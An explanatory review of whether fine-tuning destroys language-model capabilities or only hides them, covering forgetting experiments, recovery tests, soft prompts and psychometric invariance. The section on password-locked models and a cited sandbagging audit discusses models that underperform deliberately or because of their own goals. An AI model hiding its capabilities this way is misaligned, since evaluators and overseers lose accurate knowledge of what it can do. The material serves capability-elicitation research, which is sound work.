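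Their formal definition of spurious forgetting, which they give in an appendix, does not rely on the sum and has two conditions. Error on the old task must rise sharply after training on new material, and some change to the model, such as training on material that shares no knowledge with the old task, must bring the error back to its original level. A recovery to 96% does not strictly meet the second condition. The missing 4 points could be facts that the model lost or facts that the recovery training failed to bring out.

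### A collapse that reverses itself

In October 2026, Vedant Palit, Florent Draye and colleagues described a case where a model recovers old facts without training on any old material again. Their paper, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also uses invented biographies. A small Transformer, the standard type of language model, learned about two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the researchers randomly split the possible answers in half and assigned one half to each group, so the groups had no answers in common. The model then trained on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

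Recall of group B changed little at first. Recall of group A dropped to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% as training on the new people continued, and then slowly fell to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly.

A simpler version of the model, without some of the usual layers, recalled only 12% of group A's facts at its lowest point. But for 86% of group A's facts, it ranked the right answer first among the answers in group A's half. It was choosing answers from the wrong half rather than mixing up the people in group A.

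Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory. Each fact i has a key, a list of numbers that represents the question about that person:

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ.

Here μ is the part that all keys share, since questions about hometowns resemble one another. The part eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, the model's internal representation of the question. A normalization step then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second layer scores every possible answer.

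When the model learns a new fact, training adjusts the first layer to reduce the error on that fact. Because every key contains μ, the adjustment also moves the hidden states of all the old facts. The parts of the errors that differ between new facts mostly cancel out. But all the new answers lie in one half, so early in training the errors share a push toward that half. The hidden state h of every old fact therefore moves in nearly the same way:

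dh/dt ≈ −α · δ,

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts.

A made-up example shows how this hides a fact without erasing it. Suppose a person in group A is from Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 8, Denver, in the same half, a 5, and Miami, in the other half, a 4. If the common shift adds 6 to every answer in the other half, Miami rises to 10 and the model answers "Miami". Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the 6 points makes the model answer "Boston" again.

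Normalization is what later withdraws the shift. Since the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. This helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, their specific parts point to the right answers and the shared part gets in the way. Training then shrinks the shared part, and it shrinks for the old facts too. If s is the size of the shift and r is the size of the specific parts, then

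ds/dt = c · (r · g_shared − s · g_specific),

where c is always positive and each g measures how strongly that part of the state favors the right answers to the new questions. The shared part can favor the right half but not the right answer within it, so g_shared soon falls to about zero. The value of g_specific is negative at first, which makes the shift grow, and later positive, which makes it shrink. When Palit and colleagues took the normalization step out of the simplified memory, the old facts never came back.

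The lasting damage comes from smaller movements that differ from fact to fact. Each new fact also moves each old one by an amount that depends on how closely their keys match, and nothing in the training reverses these movements. In the example, they might lower Boston's score from 8 to 4.5, and then Denver would win even without the common shift. The errors in the simplified memory fit this account. When it got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

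Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the model's scores directly. At the lowest point of the collapse, they subtracted the average change in scores across group A's facts, and recall rose from 53% to 99%. In the simplified memory, they also blocked the shared change throughout training. That prevented the collapse, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Preventing a sudden drop in scores may therefore not prevent the slow loss.

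### Removing one direction from the weight changes

OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, learned its facts from ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of the 422 facts that Palit and colleagues tested. They then fine-tuned it, in separate runs, on questions about invented people and about real products with little-known manufacturers. The answers to the new questions never began with the same token as the answers to the old ones.

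Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, although the training data contained none of them. The model had missed 54 facts at the start. For 47 of these, it had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked a continuation that was not an answer even higher. All the facts it gained were among those 47. Fine-tuning had briefly made the test better at eliciting facts the model had already learned.

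Recall then collapsed. It partly recovered for invented people as the model learned the new facts, then declined again, but it never recovered for real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a name reveals about the answer. An invented person's name gives no hint of their employer, but a car's name suggests that its manufacturer makes cars. The shared part of the state therefore stays useful for learning about products, and training creates no pressure to remove it.

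They next tried to remove the shift from the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up the model's layers), they calculated the change since the start of fine-tuning, W(t) − W(0). Such a change is a sum of simple patterns, each with a single direction, and they subtracted the largest one:

W(t) − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

where u₁ and v₁ define the pattern and σ₁ is its size. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they subtracted a random pattern of the same size.

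| New facts | Training step | Old facts: no edit | Old facts: largest pattern removed | Old facts: random pattern removed | New facts: no edit | New facts: largest pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

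The edit restored many old facts, including those that further training on products had not brought back. It also removed many of the new ones, so it may simply have returned the model to an earlier point in its training. Palit and colleagues checked this for the products by comparing edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. When that share was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. When it was 66%, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore did more than reverse the training, though its advantage was small in the second comparison.

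The edit does need the untuned model's weights, because it subtracts part of the difference between the tuned and untuned weights. Subtracting the whole difference would restore every old fact and show nothing about the tuned model. This edit is better evidence because Palit and colleagues removed only one direction per matrix and chose it without using the old facts. A change that small seems unlikely to put hundreds of separate facts back. Still, they tried it on only one pretrained language model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in more ways than how much their names reveal.

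Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one form of the lost task alignment in the earlier experiment. The shift doesn't fully explain that experiment, because Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's answers from the same lists as the old people's, and in the later study answers drawn from both halves caused a slow decline with no collapse. The two studies also used different training procedures, so fine-tuning may hide facts in more than one way.

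In both studies, the apparent size of the loss depended on when the researchers tested the model, and the same can be true of reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that when models train on long worked solutions, their performance in other fields can fall at first, then recover and improve. An evaluator who tests only early in training could mistake a temporary dip for a permanent loss.

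### Reasoning in another model's style

In May 2026, researchers reported a different kind of drop after fine-tuning several language models on replies that other models had written to everyday chat requests. They tested each tuned model on 200 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), a set of olympiad problems, and a test of following instructions.

Most of the tuned models kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following. Some did much worse on the two mathematics sets, and the losses on MATH-500 were greater for harder problems. An MMLU answer needs only one token, while the mathematics problems generally need long chains of reasoning. The losses varied widely between pairs of models. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between pairs mean little.

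Imitation of weaker models doesn't fully explain the decline, because Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The damage also didn't depend only on how much the training text differed from what the model would have written. Lists of numbers produced by another model were less predictable to the tuned model than chat replies, but training on them did much less damage.

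The researchers concluded that the training had forced the models into an unfamiliar reasoning style. They use "style" to mean a model's usual phrases and steps, its ways of breaking down a problem, and the checks it makes as it works. For example, Qwen models normally use mathematical notation and formatted headings, but stopped after training on replies from Llama-8B, a smaller model that rarely uses them in chat.

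The best evidence for this explanation came from a second round of training. The researchers took models that had trained on Llama-8B's replies and briefly trained them on the models' own chat replies from before the first round. Most of them quickly regained their original scores. General chat replies are a poor way to teach olympiad mathematics, so the models had probably kept most of the ability. The chat requests did include some simple mathematics problems. When the researchers removed these from the first round, they saw the same drop in scores, but the problems may still have helped the models recover in the second round.

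The researchers also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue. They gave a tuned Qwen model openings written by the untuned Qwen. An opening can help by setting the style, but it can also reveal part of the solution. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the same openings to Llama models. The tuned Qwen improved much faster, which suggests that the style mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker model may also be less able to finish a partial solution.

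In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on an even mixture of its own replies, labelled mode A, and another model's replies, labelled mode B. The model got worse at mathematics when the prompt contained the mode B label, but not when it contained the mode A label. The same weights could therefore support both good and bad reasoning, and learning the other model's style had not caused general damage.

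This control is weaker evidence about a model trained only on another model's replies, because half of the training in the two-mode experiment was practice in the model's own style. That practice may have protected an ability that ordinary fine-tuning would have harmed. The experiment still shows that learning to imitate another model need not destroy the ability to reason well.

### Cases that recovered poorly

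Repeated sampling can show whether good solutions have only become less likely, but it gave a more mixed result. The researchers compared an untuned Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and a version trained on Llama-8B's replies, allowing up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. The gap between them narrowed with more attempts but did not close. The tuned model may have lost the ability to solve some of the problems, or it may now solve them too rarely to succeed within 64 attempts.

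Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Deleting the additions would restore the untuned model exactly, so it's no surprise that much of its ability could still be recovered. The researchers therefore repeated some of the tests with training that changed all the weights. The Qwen model regained all of its lost performance after training on its own earlier replies, but Llama-70B did not fully recover. In the two-mode test, Llama-70B also did badly in both modes, while two Qwen models kept the modes separate.

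The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which restored performance only in some cases. They thought better training settings might have recovered more, so these failures are only weak evidence that the ability was gone.

An unfamiliar voice alone doesn't cause the problem. When the researchers trained models on replies that the same models had written in the voice of a pirate, the models' mathematical performance suffered little or not at all. The problem seems to depend on whether the reasoning in the replies is the model's own. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports a related pattern. Training on text from another source substantially changed both a model's outputs and its internal representations, while training on its own outputs helped it transfer mathematical skill to other fields. The changes in internal representations suggest that more than the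 surface style is different, but they don't show that the model has lost the old ability.

### Is bad reasoning a lost capability?

Suppose a fine-tuned model still reasons well when given an opening in its old style, but without one it always uses the new style and usually gets hard problems wrong. Whether it has lost a capability depends on whether the style of its reasoning counts as part of the ability.

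One answer is that the capability survives. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They compare some language model failures to those of a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. On this view, the old style is like the pen and paper, and a test without it underestimates the model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly treats competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and warns against concluding from bad performance that they are missing. This answer is also supported by the generous rule Harding and Sharadin describe, under which reliable success in some set of conditions is enough.

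The other answer is that the capability is gone, at least from the model as it stands. Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary factor only if it is independent of the ability in question. In their example, a model asked which of two sentences is more grammatical often does worse than when an evaluator compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Stating a judgment about grammar is not part of knowing the grammar, so asking the model for a judgment demands something extra.

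Reasoning style is much harder to separate from reasoning. The May researchers count checks and ways of breaking a problem down as part of style, but these are a large part of solving a mathematics problem. A model that no longer checks its work has become worse at mathematics, even if it would still check its work if someone else started the solution.

Millière and Rathkopf also propose a causal test of whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. When a model solves a long problem, its written steps help produce the answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If the tuned model goes wrong in those steps, the failure lies in the process that normally produces success. Their test can therefore support a finding of capability loss, although their general argument leans toward elicitation failure.

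Which answer is right depends partly on what it takes to restore the good reasoning. If a short instruction to work in the old style is enough, the tuned model has the capability under any reasonable way of asking. If the evaluator has to supply an opening written by the untuned model, some of the reasoning may come from that model. If only further training works, the tuned model can't currently do the task, however little training it needs.

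Palit and colleagues could rank a fixed list of hometowns and see that the right one still came first in its half of the list. A long solution has no fixed list of alternatives to rank, so whether the ability to produce it is hidden or erased depends partly on how much help the model needs. The fully retrained Qwen model needed only some training on its own earlier chat replies to recover the ability. Llama-70B either needed more help or had lost something that such training could not restore.

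## What retraining and re-prompting can prove

The training that restored the Qwen model's mathematics was a recovery test, a small, controlled intervention that shows whether lost performance returns. An evaluator who takes such a result as proof that the capability survived relies on three premises:

1. Performance returned after a small intervention.
2. The intervention was too small to teach the capability.
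3. The test questions did not overlap with the intervention.

If all three premises hold, the model must have had the capability beforehand. The experiment with 200,000 invented people meets them about as well as any experiment can, but each premise can fail for arithmetic or programming.

### Did the capability return?

Retraining or re-prompting may raise a score only by improving the answer's format, so the evaluator should score content and format separately before and after the intervention.

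Performance also has to return in the tuned model itself. *Spectral Unforgetting* repairs a tuned model by keeping the largest patterns in the change to each weight matrix and discarding the rest as noise. In 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a model's test score by at least 3 points, the repair reversed 81% of the drop on average. The repaired models kept 97% of their score on the task they were tuned for.

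The repair uses no training data, so it can't have taught the models anything from examples. But like the edit by Palit and colleagues, it restores part of the old weights. That edit removed the largest pattern, while this repair keeps it, so moving a model toward its old weights may help in several ways. Because both methods use the old weights, they are weaker evidence about the tuned model than an intervention that starts from its weights alone.

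### Could the intervention have taught it?

A hundred examples may sound like too few to teach mathematics, but the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure learning in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record how improbable it found the right answer: 1 bit if it gave the answer a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. They add these up and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

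EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L,

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for example i, and L is the finished model's average on new examples.

Suppose two models both start at 4 bits per answer and both reach 0.5 bits after 100 examples. The first gets there after a single example, so its total above that final level is 4 + 99 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5, or 3.5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 2.25 bits over the 100 examples, so its total is 225 − 50, or 175 bits. The first model took in one-fiftieth as much information to reach the same level, so it probably had the ability already.

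A single example can greatly improve a model's performance when the model has the ability and only needs to know which task to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example shows the model which kind of response is wanted.

Their paper is mostly theory, but experiments support it. *Bits That Count* used the same measure on several model families and found that drawing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, though so few weights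 have little room to store a method of solving equations. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap.

The size of the weight change is a much worse guide. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) looked at a small Qwen model whose GSM8K score had risen from 59.5% to 64.5% after its developer's further training. When the researchers replaced the developer's changes with random ones of the same size, the model scored between 4% and 6%. So a small change to the weights doesn't show that training taught the model nothing.

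Plotting the score against the number of examples is more informative than testing once. Suppose a model scores 48% before the recovery training, then 66%, 70%, 71% and 71% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. It probably had most of the ability at the start. If the later scores are instead 49%, 54%, 71% and 86%, it probably learned the ability from the examples. The score after 100 examples is 71% in both cases, so testing only at that point would not distinguish them.

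Counting can sometimes show that the examples didn't teach a model everything it can do after seeing them. Suppose a task has 50 unrelated rules and each example illustrates one at random. Covering all 50 takes about 225 examples on average. If a model applies all 50 after only 10 examples, it must have learned at least 40 of them earlier, because 10 examples can illustrate at most 10 rules.

An early jump may come from learning the format, which takes only a few examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the words of the answer. The evaluator can also train another copy of the tuned model on the same questions with random answers. A model can't learn the right answers from random ones, so if this copy also rises well above chance, the tuned model already had much of the knowledge being tested.

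### Overlap and the comparison model

Removing test questions from the training examples prevents the model from memorizing the answers. This is enough when the test covers unrelated facts. For a skill such as arithmetic, the evaluator also needs to give the same training to a comparison model that never had the skill, to see how much of it the training teaches.

Suppose a tuned model scores 48% on a set of four-option questions. After training on 100 examples that don't appear in the test, it scores 71%. A comparison model trained on the same examples goes from 25% to 31%.

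The tuned model scores 48% under the original prompt, which is still better than guessing. It scores 71% after the extra training, but that doesn't show what it could do before that training. The 23-point gain might come from elicitation, teaching or both.

The comparison model's 25% matches guessing, which is consistent with lacking the capability, though a model that had the capability but could not show it might score the same. Its gain of 6 points is an estimate of what 100 examples can teach from scratch, including how to handle the format. The remaining 17 points of the tuned model's gain seem to depend on something it already had.

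On a test of 100 questions, the 17-point difference would have a standard error of about 9.3 points, assuming the four scores are independent. The 95% interval would run from −1 to 35, so all of it could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the interval would run from 11 to 23.

Even a reliable 17 points doesn't prove that the model still had the capability. It may have kept only related abilities that made relearning faster, as someone who knows algebra picks up physics more quickly. The ideal comparison model would differ from the tuned model only in the capability in question. Researchers can build such a pair with invented facts, but rarely with ordinary skills. A smaller or older model is a weaker substitute because it may learn everything more slowly, which would make the estimate of 6 points too low.

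### From new prompts to soft prompts

The less information an intervention gives a model, the less it can teach, so success with a less informative one is better evidence that the model already had the capability. A new prompt usually gives the least information. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a prompt as reasonable unless it supplies the capability itself. They would allow a prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

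In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 33.5% on multiple-choice questions written in symbols, and 80.5% after the researchers added its chat template to the prompt. The template contains nothing about the questions, so the model could already answer most of them.

Worked examples in a prompt give the model more information. *OraclePhys* (2026) fine-tuned models on structural mechanics and asked them to rank the stories of a building. In two cases, a tuned model did worse than the untuned one, but both deficits disappeared when every prompt included two worked examples. The untuned model's score hardly changed, which suggests that the examples taught little about the task and mainly showed the tuned models how to present a ranking. A model trained on rankings did slightly worse with the examples, apparently because its training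 prompts had contained none.

Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to succeed but no new information. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* to compare the pass@20 scores of untuned models and instruction-tuned versions. They tested 16 models, the largest with a trillion parameters.

On GSM8K without worked examples, the untuned Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version about 58%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, they solved 95.4% and 91.5%. The tuned model could therefore solve most of the problems, but 20 attempts without the examples had not shown this. More attempts help little if the prompt keeps leading the model to the wrong approach.

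However, the two groups' attempts were generated differently. For each untuned model, Munjal and colleagues started each attempt with a different first token and then followed the most probable continuation. For the tuned models, they used ordinary random sampling, which may have produced less varied attempts. The results also depended on the grader. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B trailed the untuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and 0.8 under another.

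The results on medical calculations need even more caution. An untuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 93% of the diagnosis questions, close to the 97% of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, so 20 varied guesses may be enough to answer many of these questions correctly. The table also gives two unrelated untuned models identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

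A soft prompt replaces written instructions with a few vectors (lists of numbers). Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models and seven datasets in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. They used only 10 vectors, which together contain about 0.0006% as many numbers as a 7-billion-weight model, and trained them for 80 steps on about 640 examples. The scores were significantly better than those from written prompts, with or without worked examples.

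In a blog post with the same title, Erkan reports that the share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100% after about 40 steps for multiple-choice questions and 80 for open-ended ones. Accuracy stayed flat when the researchers scored answers regardless of format, which suggests that the vectors had taught the models no new knowledge.

That flat line is better evidence than the small number of vectors, since 640 examples could teach a model a lot. But on open-ended questions, the judge gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One untuned model worked out a problem correctly, then kept repeating the question and giving wrong answers. Giving full credit for such replies could overstate what a model knew before training and so hide a later gain.

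Soft prompts can also change more than format. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), a soft prompt removed 87% of the difference between a model's predictions and those of a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work removed at most 2.1%. The model may already have been able to check its work, but the soft prompt affected its reasoning. Inspecting the soft prompt's vectors would not have revealed this, because at least 84% of them in each model were still closest to the word they had started from.

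A forum post, *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, describes a test closer to the case where a score drops after fine-tuning. The test used a soft prompt to reverse the chat training of TinyLlama, a small model. If a soft prompt restores a fine-tuned model's score, the ability came either from the model's weights or from the examples used to train the prompt. Training a soft prompt for a comparison model on the same examples helps to tell which.

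### Hidden capabilities with a known answer

Brief fine-tuning is the strongest of these interventions. To test how well it works, evaluators need models that they know have a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The evaluator tries to restore performance without the password, and the score with the password shows how much performance there was to recover.

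The table shows what happened when they trained locked models on good demonstrations.

| Task | Locked model | Demonstrations needed for most of the recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | A few | Well below the score with the password |
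| MMLU | Mistral-7B | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

MMLU probably took more demonstrations because a single-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution. A single demonstration is very unlikely to have taught a model to program. The weaker models did badly even after training on good answers to a tenth of the problems, although they came from an older and less capable family.

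Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, just as well as training on all areas did, even when each area had its own password. Overlap between the training and test questions therefore doesn't explain the recovery.

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the weaker model's answers. This slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, even though those answers were poor. Some of the recovery may therefore come from any disruption to the model's learned behavior, but the effect was too small to explain the main results.

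Locked models trained on bad demonstrations from Llama-7B ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognize right answers, recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model with 1 billion parameters, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

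These tests may make recovery look easier than it usually is. The training that locks a model also includes examples that exercise the hidden capability, while ordinary fine-tuning on legal documents includes no mathematics. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as those locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

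### When nothing comes back

Failure to recover a capability is weak evidence that it was lost, because another prompt or better examples might have worked. For example, the locked model that explained errors in code fell well short of its full score when it trained on reference explanations written by GPT-4, but came very close after training on explanations from a strong version of the same model. An evaluator who had tried only the GPT-4 explanations could have wrongly reported that the capability was lost.

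How much a failure to recover a capability proves depends on how often the test finds hidden capabilities. Suppose an evaluator thinks a capability is equally likely to be hidden or gone, and the test wrongly reports a recovery in 10% of cases where the capability is gone. If the test finds 90% of hidden capabilities, a failure lowers the probability that this one is hidden from 50% to 10%. If it finds half of them, the probability falls only to 36%.

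Evaluators can estimate how often a recovery procedure misses hidden capabilities by running it on similar models known to have them. If it restores nearly all of those capabilities, its failure on a fine-tuned model is stronger evidence that the capability is lost. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may have hidden the capability in a way that is harder to reverse.

### Giving every model the same training

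A recovery test usually gives extra training only to the model that did badly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose training every model on the same task before comparing any of them. They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and asked whether those trained after November 2023 were better than older ones. They described a model's accuracy A as

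A = a · max(0, log C − c) + d · N + r,

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is the advantage of a newer model that used the same computation.

That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on 600,000 mathematics problems. In both cases the advantage shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

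They also created a gap themselves by giving only some copies of the older models this task training. The trained copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they trained both groups further, the gaps fell to 0.6 points. Equal training can therefore remove an advantage that came from practice at the task.

There is good evidence that the original gap on MMLU came from the format. When the researchers scored the probability of each answer's text without listing the options, the newer models' advantage fell to 0.8 points, even without extra training. On two other tests, the groups were about equal until the researchers listed the options, which put the newer models more than 11 points ahead.

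The evidence for GSM8K is weaker. Training on 600,000 problems could easily teach a model math it never knew. If fine-tuning had erased a model's arithmetic ability, that much training might restore it and hide the loss. Equal scores afterward therefore don't show that the two models started with the same knowledge.

Models can still differ in ability after the same training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) trained four pretrained models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them on software repairs. The models ranked in the same order before and after this training, though that would happen by chance one time in 24.

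Another objection is that equal training measures a model's potential, but its users care about how it behaves now. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organizers responded by letting everyone do it. Equal preparation is a fairer test of who could run fastest, but it doesn't change who would have won that year. Their method suits a developer choosing a pretrained model to fine-tune, since developers rarely release such models without further training.

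Both questions matter for a tuned model. Suppose the untuned version of the model in the earlier example scores 74% before training on the same 100 examples and 76% after. Training both versions on those examples shrinks the gap between them from 26 points to 5. If the developer releases the tuned model as it stands, users get the 26-point drop, whatever caused it, but if the developer can first train it on the 100 examples without undoing the legal training, only 5 points are left to explain.

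## When scores from two models measure the same thing

The difference between two models' scores measures a difference in ability only if the test works the same way for both. Examiners face the same problem when they compare groups of people. Recent immigrants may score lower on a mathematics exam full of long word problems than native speakers who are no better at mathematics. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, has a formal condition for when such a comparison is fair, and evaluators can apply much of it when they compare a language model before and after fine-tuning.

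### Latent ability and the factor model

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so psychometricians treat it as a latent quantity and infer it from a pattern of answers. In the linear factor model, a test-taker's score x on one item is

x = τ + λη + ε.

An item is a question with its format and scoring rule. The latent ability η has an arbitrary scale, so 0 can stand for the ability of the untuned model. The intercept τ is the expected score of a test-taker with η = 0, and the loading λ is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The error ε averages zero and covers everything else, including luck and any knowledge that only this item requires.

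Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the loading as Cov(x, η)/Var(η), which is how much the item score x and the ability η vary together, divided by how much the ability varies. We learn nothing about the ability from an item with a loading of zero, however hard the item is.

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test is invariant if

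F(x | η, g) = F(x | η),

where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group a test-taker belongs to. Among test-takers of equal ability, in other words, the group makes no difference to the scores. The groups can still have different averages, as long as the difference comes from ability.

Psychometricians usually test for invariance in four steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to match in both groups | What it permits |
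|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which abilities | Describing both groups with the same set of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | Comparing how strongly ability is related to something else, such as model size |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Comparing the groups' average ability |
| Strict | The variance of ε as well | Attributing differences in raw scores, including their spread, to ability |

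If the errors follow a normal distribution, strict invariance amounts to Meredith's full condition. Claiming that fine-tuning lowered a model's ability means comparing averages, which requires scalar invariance. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) likewise argues that matching loadings are necessary but not enough for comparing people with language models.

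### Splitting a 20-point drop

Suppose that fine-tuning leaves an item's loading unchanged. The item's expected score is τ₀ + λη₀ before and τ₁ + λη₁ after, so the change is

Δx = Δτ + λΔη.

The term λΔη is the effect of capability loss, and Δτ is a shift in how the item works, which could come from a faulty search phrase or an unsuitable prompt layout.

Suppose a test has two items, each scored from 0 to 100 by averaging many attempts. The untuned model scores 70 on both. Item A has a loading of 10 and item B a loading of 30, so B is three times as sensitive to ability. The table shows three ways for the average to fall from 70 to 50. We assume that item A works as it did before, so any change in A's score comes from ability.

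| Tuned score on A | Tuned score on B | Δη | Expected change in B from ability | Δτ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | −1 | −30 | 0 |
| 65 | 35 | −0.5 | −15 | −20 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

If the tuned model scores 60 and 40, the whole drop is capability loss. If it scores 70 and 30, the model has lost nothing and item B has stopped working properly. If it scores 65 and 35, capability loss accounts for 10 points of the drop in the average and the shift in item B accounts for the other 10.

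The result depends on the assumption that item A's intercept did not change. Scores of 60 and 40 could also come from a model that lost no ability, if the intercepts fell by 10 and 30. An evaluator therefore needs a reason beyond the scores, such as having read the replies, to use an item as an anchor.

The formula also requires the item's loading to be the same in both models. If fine-tuning changes the loading by Δλ, the score changes by Δτ + λ₀Δη + η₁Δλ. The last term depends on the fine-tuned model's ability, so no single number describes how the item shifted.

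### Right and wrong answers

A straight line is a poor description of a single right-or-wrong answer. In the example, a model with η = 2 would be expected to score 130 on item B. The two-parameter logistic model avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit P = log(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

Here P is the probability of a right answer and θ is the latent ability, the counterpart of η. The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a measures how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. Since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, a corresponds to the loading and −ab to the intercept, so invariance requires a and b to be the same for both groups.

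The large school assessments TIMSS and PISA use this model. So does *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, which tested 38 language models on medical questions.

When a = 1, a fall from 70% to 50% lowers the logit by 0.85, so either θ fell by 0.85 or b rose by that amount. The same loss of ability would lower a score of 98% on another question only to about 95%. A single loss of ability can therefore cause a fall of 20 points on one question and 3 on another, and an evaluator who compared percentage points might wrongly conclude that one question had shifted.

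In the formula, P approaches zero for a very weak model, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. Psychometricians often add a minimum probability to account for guessing, which requires estimating another parameter for each question.

Item response models estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together, from a table of many test-takers' answers to many questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did this with 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

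### One ability or several

A single θ is often too simple. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general ability θ₀ and on an ability θₖ specific to its benchmark:

logit P = a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b.

They then estimated how each ability varied with model size and type of training. Models with instruction training or a chat template scored 1.82 higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 0.22 lower on general ability. By comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised general ability by 1.05. Averaging all the benchmarks into one score would mix these opposite effects.

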